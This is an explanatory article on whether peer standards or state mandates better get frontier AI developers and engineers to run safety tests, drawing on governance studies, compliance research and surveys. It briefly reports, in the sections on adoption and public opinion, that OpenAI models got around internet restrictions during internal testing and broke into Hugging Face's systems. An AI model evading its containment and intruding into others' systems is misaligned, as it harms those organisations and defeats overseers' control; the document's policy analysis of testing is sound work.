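# Professional self-regulation and state mandates for AI safety testing

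## What is the difference between a professional standard and a state mandate for AI testing?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. This testing can be governed by a professional standard or a state mandate. A professional standard, or peer standard, comes from people in the same line of work as those who apply it, such as a professional society, a group of researchers or an organisation that specialises in testing models, and it may not be binding. A state mandate comes from a legislature or a public authority and carries a penalty for refusal. Much of the argument over which to prefer concerns technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, test and release the models. If they accept a colleague's rule more readily than an official's, a peer standard without a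 penalty might change more than a law does.

In late 2026, outside testing of frontier models still depended on the goodwill of a few companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Some governments want to end that dependence. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers, with a regulator, independent evaluation of models and "significant penalties". No draft law came with the announcement, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

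### Safety evaluations and the people who run them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or behaviours, or whether its safeguards hold. The capabilities that worry people most include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting destructive cyberattacks and evading human control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives all three as examples. A capability test sets the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how often it succeeds. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards as an adversary would. A human uplift test measures how much the model adds to what its user could already do, and a controllability test checks whether operators can stop or override the system.

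The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. A company can therefore run every test on a list and still learn less than it hoped about its system's risks.

Most testing starts inside the company, where staff have full access to the model but their employer has a financial stake in the result. A small group of specialists works outside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, so they see little of how the developer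 uses the model internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first one, which METR carried out in March 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting evaluators on such terms. Disputes over what those evaluators may publish began almost immediately, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

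### What a testing standard specifies

A usable standard specifies what to test, when to test it, who does the testing, and what result stops a release. If the standard omits the timing, a company can test an early version and ship a later one. Without a stopping condition, it can release the model even after a bad result.

Rule-makers can give these answers in more or less detail. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a high-level principle (frontier AI systems should be safe and secure) with a specific rule (developers must evaluate for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol). A specific rule gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it becomes outdated quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle is more adaptable but harder to enforce. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators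 and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and move towards rules as knowledge grows. They also argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. If both claims are right, there is reason to let developers devise the tests and have another group judge whether they suffice.

Rule-makers omit the stopping condition more often than any other part of a testing rule. Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that assessment results should decide whether and how a company deploys a model, with options ranging from unrestricted release, to release with added safeguards, to no release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen jurisdictions and the European Union. It found that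 the great majority of testing provisions name a kind of test but set no threshold or benchmark and do not define failure.

### Who writes, who checks, and what happens to those who refuse

Peer standards and state mandates can differ in who writes the standard, who checks whether developers meet it, and what happens, if anything, to a developer that declines. Real arrangements mix peer and state roles freely. The government examples below, and the account of METR and Apollo Research, come from Schwab and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations that researchers published in 2025.

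| Example | Who writes it | Who checks | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Researchers | Readers of the developer's own report | Nothing in law |
| Pre-release testing by METR and Apollo Research | Largely the evaluators | The evaluators, where the developer lets them in | Nothing in law |
| Singapore's AI Verify testing framework | Government | The company that chooses to use it | Nothing in law |
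| UK AI Security Institute's evaluations | A state institute | The same institute, on models that companies submit | Nothing in law |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Legislature | The developer, under a regulator's supervision | Fines |
| Certification in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone | A public authority | Private certifiers that the authority has approved | Breach of a rule that is mandatory within the zone |

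Singapore and Britain show that a government can write a standard, and even run the tests, without making testing mandatory. The UK institute has no statutory power to demand a model or to order changes to one. The EU's Article 55 is a mandate. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but lets them do the testing themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that the EU's Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories, calls for independent external assessors under specified conditions. A company's own safety framework is furthest from Article 55, because the company writes it, checks it and decides what a breach means.

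A developer that refuses testing can also face consequences that no statute imposes. Japan puts testing requirements into government purchasing, so a supplier that refuses them loses the state as a customer but faces no other penalty. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the firms concerned read ministry guidance as an order. Such guidance is formally voluntary, but an engineer working under it may not notice how it differs from a mandate.

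A voluntary testing standard can become a mandate even if the tests and the people who run them stay the same. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models, with a board of technical experts, most of them independent. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes his two stages. At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Only the second stage would be a mandate, though the same experts might run the same tests in both.

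In co-regulation, private bodies write or check standards and the state gives them legal force. The Dubai scheme is a small working example. Larger plans include the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly preparing (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), and the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

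### How governments answer the question of who checks

The best available count comes from Schwab and colleagues, whose dataset held 136 provisions on evaluation and verification as of 30 July 2026. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some instruments allow either, so the counts cannot be added together, and the thirty do not all require an outside assessor. Outside assessment tends to come at certification, after development, and often through rules borrowed from banking supervision or data protection.

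Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings.

These numbers come from a working paper and have several limitations. The study covers places that host no frontier developer, which excludes China and the United States (and with it California's SB 53). The sample is not random, and a statute and a paragraph in a strategy document each count as one provision. The study also leaves out voluntary industry commitments, so it cannot be used to tell whether peers write stricter standards than governments do. Still, most of these provisions allow the organisation under test to assess itself, so a government rule does not necessarily bring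 a government inspector. Critics usually make the same complaint about self-regulation.

### Two kinds of self-regulation

In professional self-regulation, members of an occupation set and enforce standards for one another as individuals. For example, a medical council can strike a doctor off its register. In industry self-regulation, the members are companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry safety group that included every major American frontier developer except xAI in July 2026. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, is also an industry body. It polices Wall Street brokers with industry money and under government oversight. Bodies like this, which write rules for their members and discipline them, are called self-regulatory organisations.

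A manager might ask an engineer to approve a safety test that she considers too short. Under an industry scheme, the company is responsible for the breach, and any consequences for her are between her and her employer. Under a professional scheme, she is personally responsible, could lose her professional standing, and has the same duty in her next job. This gives her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but it also exposes her to a risk that her manager may not share.

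"Peer" can mean a fellow company or a fellow engineer. A standards body that developers fund is a body of the companies' peers, and engineers may see its rules as coming from management rather than from colleagues, even when its board is full of scientists. Evidence that doctors heed other doctors therefore does not directly apply to such a body. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called industry self-regulation an important first step but judged it unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention.

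### Accreditation, certification and licensing

Certification, accreditation and licensing are kinds of formal approval that are easy to confuse. In certification, an assessor states that a product, system or person meets a standard. In accreditation, a recognised body finds that an organisation meets a standard or is competent to test others. Under licensing, the law allows only approved people or organisations to do certain work.

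In Dubai's financial free zone, the data protection commissioner accredits certification bodies, which then certify AI systems. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would likewise have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Accreditation applies to the certifier and gives no information about any particular system. Both accreditation and certification differ from the underlying testing, which produces evidence about what a model does. A certificate records that someone has compared a claim with a standard, so its value is limited by the quality of that standard.

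A developer without a certificate may look less trustworthy but can usually go on selling, while a developer without a required licence has to stop. Licensing of this kind has only been proposed for AI, most sweepingly by US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal on 1 October 2026. Her framework, which has not yet been introduced as a bill, would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress to operate at all, with reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If a law forbids release without a certificate, the certifier is also in effect issuing licences.

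### Four levels of adoption

Whether engineers "take up" a standard can mean four different things, which a hypothetical rule helps to distinguish. Under this rule, before releasing a model, a developer must give testers who did not build it ten working days to see whether the model can break into a practice company network unaided. If it succeeds in more than two of fifty attempts, the developer must delay the release until new safeguards bring the number down.

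- **Endorsing.** Asked in a survey, most of the company's engineers call this a good rule.
- **Formally adopting.** The chief executive writes the rule into the release procedure and appoints someone to sign the form.
- **Following it in daily work.** The testers get their ten days, on the version that customers will receive. The model succeeds three times, and the launch slips.
- **Becoming safer as a result.** Fewer real networks suffer break-ins than would have without the rule.

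Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. The engineers may approve of a rule that their employer never adopts. The company may adopt it and then, in a hurried launch week, allow four days of testing on an older version, and the appointed person may sign anyway. This is symbolic compliance, in which a company creates the documents and offices a rule requires but works as it did before. Even faithful testing may not make the world safer, because the practice network may look nothing like a real one or the danger may arise somewhere the rule doesn't cover. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so a check on the finished model just before release would have come too late.

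People can also adopt or follow a standard without endorsing it. Engineers can follow a rule they despise if the release software blocks any release that lacks a test result. Technical staff decide whether to endorse and follow a standard, while executives and lawyers decide whether the company adopts it. Every developer might therefore formally adopt a standard on the day a law requires it, even if none of the testers support it. Testers might also support a research community's standard for years without any company adding it to its release procedure.

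A survey of researchers is evidence about endorsement, and a count of published company policies is evidence about formal adoption. To learn whether staff follow a rule, someone has to look at test logs, interview the testers or watch them work. It is harder still to establish whether the rule improves safety, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and the worst accidents are too rare to count. Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions provides no evidence at any of these four levels, because they recorded the instruments' provisions and did not observe whether anyone complies.

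## Why would engineers follow one kind of rule more readily than another?

A proper safety test takes working days and computing time, and sometimes delays a launch. People accept these burdens because they fear a penalty, care what colleagues think of them, or believe the rule is right. A state mandate relies mainly on fear of the penalty, while a peer standard relies on colleagues' opinions and belief in the rule. Which one engineers follow more readily depends on how strong each motive is and whether adding a penalty weakens the other two.

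### A simple model of compliance

Suppose that a team runs a test properly when

c ≤ pF + r + v

Here c is the burden of the test on the team. If the team skips the test or does it badly, it is caught with probability p and faces a penalty F, so the expected penalty is pF. The team also loses standing among its peers, and r is the size of that loss. The strength of the team's own wish to follow a rule it thinks right is v. All the terms are measured in the same arbitrary unit, called points.

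The economic theory of crime, which draws heavily on a 1968 article by Gary Becker, concentrates on pF and predicts that people obey a law when the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, object that this doesn't explain why most people obey laws with only mild penalties. The terms r and v are included to account for that obedience.

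In an invented example, 100 teams have testing costs spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, and the penalty F is 300. Sixty teams are close to their profession, meaning their members publish, attend conferences and look for their next job among people who know their work. A peer standard gives these teams a combined motive (r plus v) of 40 points, but gives the other forty teams only 10. Because costs are spread evenly, a motive of 40 points covers the cost of testing for 40 per cent of the sixty teams.

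| Arrangement | Of the 60 close teams | Of the 40 other teams | Total testing properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer standard alone | 24 (40 points) | 4 (10 points) | 28 |
| Mandate alone, p = 0.2 | 36 (60 points) | 24 (60 points) | 60 |
| Mandate alone, p = 0.05 | 9 (15 points) | 6 (15 points) | 15 |
| Both, p = 0.2, close teams lose 10 points of v | 54 (90 points) | 28 (70 points) | 82 |

The mandate matches the peer standard when 300p = 28, which makes the detection rate p about 0.093, or roughly one skipped test in eleven. Below that rate, the regulator gets less testing than the profession gets without any penalty.

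These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Because costs are spread evenly, each extra point of motive leads the same number of additional teams to test. If costs were instead spread evenly between 60 and 100 points, neither rule alone would lead any team to test, but the two together would lead 55 to do so. The example also assumes that a team's closeness to the profession is unrelated to the cost of its tests or the danger of its models. If the forty other teams build the most dangerous models, 28 careful teams may reduce the risk very little.

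The most questionable assumption is that engineers attach no value to obeying the law, so that r and v are zero under a mandate alone. If every team gave the mandate 20 points for being a fair law, 80 teams would test at the higher detection rate and 35 at the lower one, which is more than the peer standard achieves. The break-even detection rate would fall to about 0.027. The example also puts the peer standard at a disadvantage in one respect, because it includes no penalty for breaking that standard. A self-regulatory organisation could add one by enforcing its rules strictly.

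### Legitimacy and fair procedure

The social psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people obey authorities largely because they think they should. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, compares two ways of getting employees to follow rules. The "command-and-control" approach relies on surveillance and sanctions, while the "self-regulatory" approach relies on employees' own values. "Self-regulatory" here means that each employee regulates herself, not that a profession regulates its members. Two judgments matter in this approach: legitimacy, the belief that the organisation is entitled to have its rules obeyed, and moral congruence, the belief that the rules fit one's own sense of right and wrong.

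Tyler holds that both judgments come mainly from procedural justice, which is how fairly an authority makes and applies its rules. People judge an authority fair when it treats them with respect, decides neutrally and lets them explain themselves. The authority does not have to be a peer, so a ministry that consults engineers and treats companies alike could earn more legitimacy than a standards committee that two large developers dominate. Surveys of AI researchers' trust in different institutions can suggest where v is likely to be high, but they do not show whether anyone would act on that trust.

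Steven Blader and Tyler tested the theory on employees and described the results in an article for NYU Stern. They first collected 540 confidential questionnaires from a division of a multinational bank. Staff reported how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they neglected work rules. The questionnaire measured legitimacy with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and fear of sanctions with questions about how closely supervisors watched and how much being caught would hurt. Legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than surveillance and sanctions did.

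Bank employees may overstate their own compliance in a questionnaire, so Blader and Tyler ran a second study of workers across the United States and obtained supervisors' ratings for many of them. They concluded that values generally mattered more than sanctions. But in the employees' own reports, the belief that someone would notice now predicted all three kinds of behaviour, and command-and-control influenced ordinary compliance more than values did. Values still better explained who broke rules and who followed them unobserved.

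The result for unobserved behaviour matters most for safety testing, because an outsider can easily check that a test took place but not how hard the testers tried. A tester who gives up after a few obvious prompts may fill in the same form in the same way as one who spends a week looking for a way past the safeguards. In the model, p is close to zero for this kind of effort, so compliance has to come almost entirely from r and v. Incentives may have modest effects even on behaviour that managers can see. Tyler cites an estimate from his earlier workplace research with Blader that incentives accounted for about ten per cent of the variation in employees' behaviour.

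The authority in both studies is the employer, and neither study compares a peer's rule with a government's. They support the claim that v is large, but they don't show that it is larger for a professional standard than for a law.

### Does fair treatment cause people to comply?

The studies also only observe attitudes and behaviour, so it is uncertain which causes which. An employee may both respect her employer and follow rules because she is conscientious, in which case making the employer fairer would not change what she does.

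Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have raised this objection to research on policing, where Tyler's theory has had the most influence. They accept that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to report obeying the law. But they argued in a 2017 essay that nobody had shown that making the police behave more fairly would make citizens more law-abiding. They later reviewed newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and still found the causal evidence lacking.

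Some experiments support the first part of Tyler's chain. Posch's doctoral thesis, which used a randomised trial with the Scottish police and several online experiments, reports causal evidence that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are. The evidence that reforming an institution changes what people do is still weak. Giving engineers a say in an AI testing rule might well make them like it more, but it would not necessarily improve testing.

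Laboratory experiments on voting bear more directly on the question of who makes the rule. Tyran and Feld put people into anonymous groups of three and gave each person 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pot. Each point in the pot earned half a point for every member. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each member earned 10 points more by keeping all 20 points than by contributing them. The experimenters then introduced a rule requiring full contribution. The penalty for breaking it was 14 points in the severe version, enough to deter a selfish player, and 4 points in the mild version, which was too little to do so.

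The severe rule stopped nearly all free-riding. The mild rule made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it. But when a group accepted it by majority vote, the members provided the common good about three times as efficiently as they did with no rule. Tyran and Feld found that players took a yes vote as a sign that others would contribute, and contributed more when they expected others to.

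Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found that a policy raised cooperation more when the participants chose it. Groups that vote for a rule might contain more cooperative people, so the experiment was designed to remove this selection effect. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the finding in the same data but found no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. One reading is that voting helps mainly because people learn from it what others will do. That would make it relevant to frontier developers, since a developer that tests carefully can lose time to a rival that does not.

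These results favour rules that people choose for themselves, which are not quite the same as rules their peers write. Most engineers never vote on a professional standard, and a committee they have never met may seem as remote to them as a government ministry. If a whole research community openly adopted a standard, each member would learn something about the others' intentions. But the severe rule worked without any vote, so a government with a high enough pF may not need engineers' approval to get them to run at least the tests it can observe.

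### When a penalty weakens other motives

In the worked example, the close teams lose 10 points of v when the mandate arrives. Economists call this motivational crowding-out, in which an incentive displaces a moral or social reason that people already had. Without the loss, the combined arrangement would produce 88 careful teams instead of 82, so crowding-out matters little when the detection rate is high. When the rate is very low, it can make the law counterproductive. If the regulator catches one skipped test in a hundred, pF is only 3 points, and adding the mandate to the peer standard cuts the number of careful teams from 28 to 25.

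The best-known evidence for crowding-out comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded for four weeks how many parents at ten private centres came late to collect their children. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began to charge parents 10 shekels (under three dollars) for being ten or more minutes late. The average number of late parents per week at each of these centres rose from 8 before the fine to about 16 while it applied, and to nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

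One common explanation is that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a different explanation, based on information. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they could imagine that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as the child's exclusion. Parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and removing it did not restore their uncertainty. A weak AI law could similarly reassure a developer that had feared a ban or a public scandal, by showing that the usual consequence is a fine it can afford.

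The researchers did not claim that fines generally backfire, and thought a very large one would obviously have worked. A French town later had the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at 32 municipal centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced penalties. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because all of this changed at once, the comparison cannot show whether consultation or the tougher penalties caused the fall.

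People also react to the same fine differently. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid subjects in advance for a task and let them break the agreement, which left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the harm. But public-spirited subjects performed worse when they could pay their partner for the breach, while selfish ones performed better. When the money went to the experimenter instead, and so could not compensate the partner, the public-spirited subjects complied more. Fines under AI laws go to the state, which may make them feel more like punishment than a price.

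Adding the model's terms together also assumes that each motive works independently of the others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this "separability", and their survey of fifty experiments shows that it often fails. Incentives weakened other motives (crowding-out) more often than they strengthened them (crowding-in). Crowding-out can happen because incentives reveal something unflattering about the person who imposes them, suggest that the situation is commercial, or threaten people's sense of autonomy.

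Their anecdote about firefighters is closer to professional work than the day-care study. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Firefighters then claimed 13,431 sick days in a year, up from 6,432. The commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses, so anger at management may explain as much of the increase as the limit does. Engineers who already test conscientiously might likewise resent a law that assumes they do not.

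According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, peers can strengthen cooperation when they spend their own money to punish free-riders. This is better evidence for professional discipline than for unenforced peer standards. An official penalty may lead peers to police each other less, which would lower r. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which legal sanctions partly displaced social ones, but overall compliance still rose and enforcement cost less. On this evidence, crowding-out is a much stronger reason to avoid small, rarely enforced fines than to avoid mandates altogether.

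### Symbolic compliance

Besides testing properly or not testing, a team could produce the paperwork for a test without doing much testing. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how whole industries come to do this. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights law.

The statutes banned discrimination but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these between companies until having them was accepted as compliance, whether or not hiring and promotion had changed. Judges eventually treated such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman argues that organisations therefore help decide the content of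 the law that governs them.

Vague testing rules, such as the many government provisions that do not define failure, encourage the same response. A developer can publish a safety framework, appoint a responsible officer and write a long report. If regulators come to accept these as compliance, companies will have decided what the rules mean.

Suppose in the worked example a convincing report costs 5 points and the regulator, with p at 0.2, checks only whether a report exists. Under the mandate alone, all 100 teams file a report, because 5 points is far less than the expected penalty of 60. Only the 5 teams for whom a real test costs no more than the report have any reason to run the test. If the peer standard also applies, and colleagues can tell a real test from a sham, 27 teams test properly after v falls by 10 points, one fewer than under the peer standard alone. The regulator would record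 full compliance with or without the peer standard.

Vague peer standards have the same problem. Edelman's mechanism can operate when a rule is unclear, its audience wants reassurance and the actual work is hard to see, whether or not the rule comes from a government. Customers, investors and journalists can mistake a published policy for careful testing as easily as a judge can.

Peers have an advantage in recognising bad tests. An engineer who reads that a model failed a hacking exercise may ask how many attempts it had and which tools it could use, while a generalist inspector might look only at the result. But the engineer can find out only if the report includes those details or someone lets her see the work. A regulator can hire people with the same knowledge and, unlike a peer, can be given the power to demand the records.

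### Willing staff and unwilling companies

The model also treats the team as the decision-maker, which in a company it usually is not. Under the hypothetical rule that gives outside testers ten working days, an engineer's managers control the ten days, the computing power and the release date. If managers provide the time and computing power for only half of the 28 teams that would test willingly under the peer standard, 14 proper tests take place. Persuading more engineers that the standard is right increases the number of willing teams, but not the share of those teams that get what they need to test.

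An engineer who skips a safety test may lose her colleagues' respect or feel guilty, but a legal penalty usually falls on her company. The penalty therefore affects her mainly through her manager, who now has a reason to allow time for testing. A mandate may help most in a company where the staff already want to test but management will not let them. A survey showing that those staff are willing to test could be misread as evidence that no law is needed. Where managers want tests but the staff do not care, a mandate is more likely to produce paperwork than careful testing.

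Tyler's research on employees does not deal with this conflict. He assumes that a company's leaders want their employees to follow the rules, and explicitly excludes leaders who encourage rule-breaking for profit. Without that assumption, legitimacy can work against safety. An employee who believes that disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified will run a careful test for a manager who wants one, but will also stop the test on the fourth day if the manager tells her to.

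Engineers still have some power over their employer. They can refuse to sign a release form, complain to senior managers or leave, and a company that struggles to replace specialists has reason to listen, so the staff's r and v can become a cost to the company. But acting alone is risky, so an engineer is more likely to refuse if she expects her colleagues to do the same. A well-known peer standard can help because she can learn from it in advance what they consider acceptable. Managers influence that expectation too. Blader and Tyler observe that when senior managers break their own codes of conduct, employees lose faith in their authority and in the values they claim to share. An engineer who has seen her manager cut one test short has less reason to take the next one seriously.

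## Whom do AI researchers and the public trust to set the rules?

An engineer who trusts the body behind a rule has a reason to follow it even when nobody is watching. In the compliance model, that trust would raise v, the strength of her own wish to follow the rule. Pollsters and academics have asked AI researchers which institutions they trust, and staff at frontier developers have signed public letters about what companies and governments should do. None of these surveys or letters was designed to compare peer standards with state mandates, so each provides only partial evidence.

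### Scientific bodies and governments in 2019

In a 2019 survey, 524 machine-learning researchers (17 per cent of those invited) rated their trust in various institutions on a scale from 0 to 3. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies both averaged above 2.0. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, averaged 1.89.

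Scientific associations are the closest of these to a professional body, so their high score is encouraging for peer standards. But the EU, which makes binding law, scored higher than the Partnership on AI. States also set up and fund intergovernmental research bodies, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN. The respondents may have cared more about whether an institution was scientific and independent of commercial interests than about whether it belonged to a state.

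These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, ChatGPT, the EU AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum did not yet exist. Respondents who rated the EU highly had not seen it regulate AI, and no respondent could rate the specialist evaluators who now test models before release.

### What researchers think about responsibility

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, run at University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted to a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. They give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3 per cent of those invited, finished it.

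Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world impacts. The statement they agreed with doesn't specify who should enforce this responsibility. It could be a professional body that can strike engineers off its register, a regulator that can fine their employers, or a court that can award damages. "The people who create AI systems" could also mean either individual engineers or the companies they work for.

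Other answers suggest some sympathy for expert-written rules. Similar shares of researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", and that they differ from the public on who is responsible for keeping the use of AI safe. Still, people who think computer scientists understand a risk best may not think them entitled to decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

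The respondents did not want to leave matters to companies either. A majority thought the technology industry has too much say in setting research priorities, and only one in four would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43 per cent thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47 per cent of academics who thought so.

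Engineers' response to a testing standard may also depend on what it tests. Tyler's research on employees suggests that people follow rules more willingly when the rules match their own sense of right and wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI. Deliberate malicious use was the largest category, with 10.6 per cent of answers, while alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent and existential risk for 3.4 per cent. On those figures, a test of whether a model helps criminals would address a more widely shared worry than a test of whether it can escape human control. But respondents could name only one worry, so a low figure does not mean that the others dismissed the danger. Respondents also answered two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

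### Confidence in companies and in government

In summer and autumn 2024, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked AI experts and ordinary American adults more directly about confidence (1,013 and 5,410 people respectively, according to eWeek). *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of each group with little or no confidence in the US government and in US companies.

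| Group | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 53% | 55% |
| Experts at universities | Similar to company experts | 60% |
| Experts at private companies | Similar to university experts | 39% |
| All US adults | 62% | 59% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 60% |
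| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 59% |

As a group, the experts doubted companies and government about equally. Experts who worked at companies trusted companies more than the others did, by 21 percentage points, but where experts worked made little difference to their view of government. Company experts might know more about how carefully their employers behave, or they might be loyal to them. People who trust companies may also be more likely to work for them. The survey can't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, people in industry may be more willing than academics to accept a standard written by companies, but no more hostile to government rules.

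Neither of Pew's questions mentions a professional society, a research community or an independent evaluator, so the answers do not compare trust in peers with trust in the state. The two questions also concern different tasks. An expert could think that companies usually behave responsibly and that government regulates badly, yet still want a law for the companies that behave irresponsibly.

Many members of the public want more regulation from a government they distrust. Seventy per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but 55 per cent worried more that it would do too little than that it would do too much. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25 per cent of Republicans must hold both views, since the two shares add up to 125 per cent. Low trust in a government is therefore weak evidence that people oppose a mandate.

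### Public support for rules on testing

After reports in 2026 that AI systems had got into other organisations' computers during internal tests, YouGov asked the British public what rules should prevent such incidents.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Legal liability for companies whose AI systems cause damage | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of AI testing practices | 61% |
| Independent third-party audits before deployment | 42% |
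| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes of conduct | 24% |

These shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently support several measures at once. Some who favoured stricter regulation must also have favoured outside audits or voluntary codes, because those three shares alone (61, 42 and 24 per cent) add up to 127 per cent. The figures show which measures are more popular, but not how people would choose between them.

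The most popular measure about testing is also ambiguous. The incidents happened during tests, so "stricter government regulation of AI testing practices" could mean requiring developers to run more safety tests or to contain their tests better. A respondent alarmed that a test had gone wrong might have had the second in mind. The option of industry self-regulation covers a trade association's code but not necessarily a standard from a scientific society, which might have been more popular.

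YouGov also asked who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14 per cent chose the individual researchers or engineers. Among people over 65, 21 per cent chose individuals. Professional self-regulation would place duties on individuals, so the public might see it as punishing the wrong people if it replaced duties on companies.

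Public opinion matters politically because voters can reward a government for passing a law or punish it for leaving companies alone. It does not directly affect whether engineers follow a rule. Legitimacy in Tyler's sense depends on how the people subject to a rule view it, and few members of the public will ever run a safety evaluation.

### What laboratory staff have asked for

Engineers at frontier developers have expressed some of their views in open letters. The largest recent letter on government policy toward AI risk is "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that companies might be close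 to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

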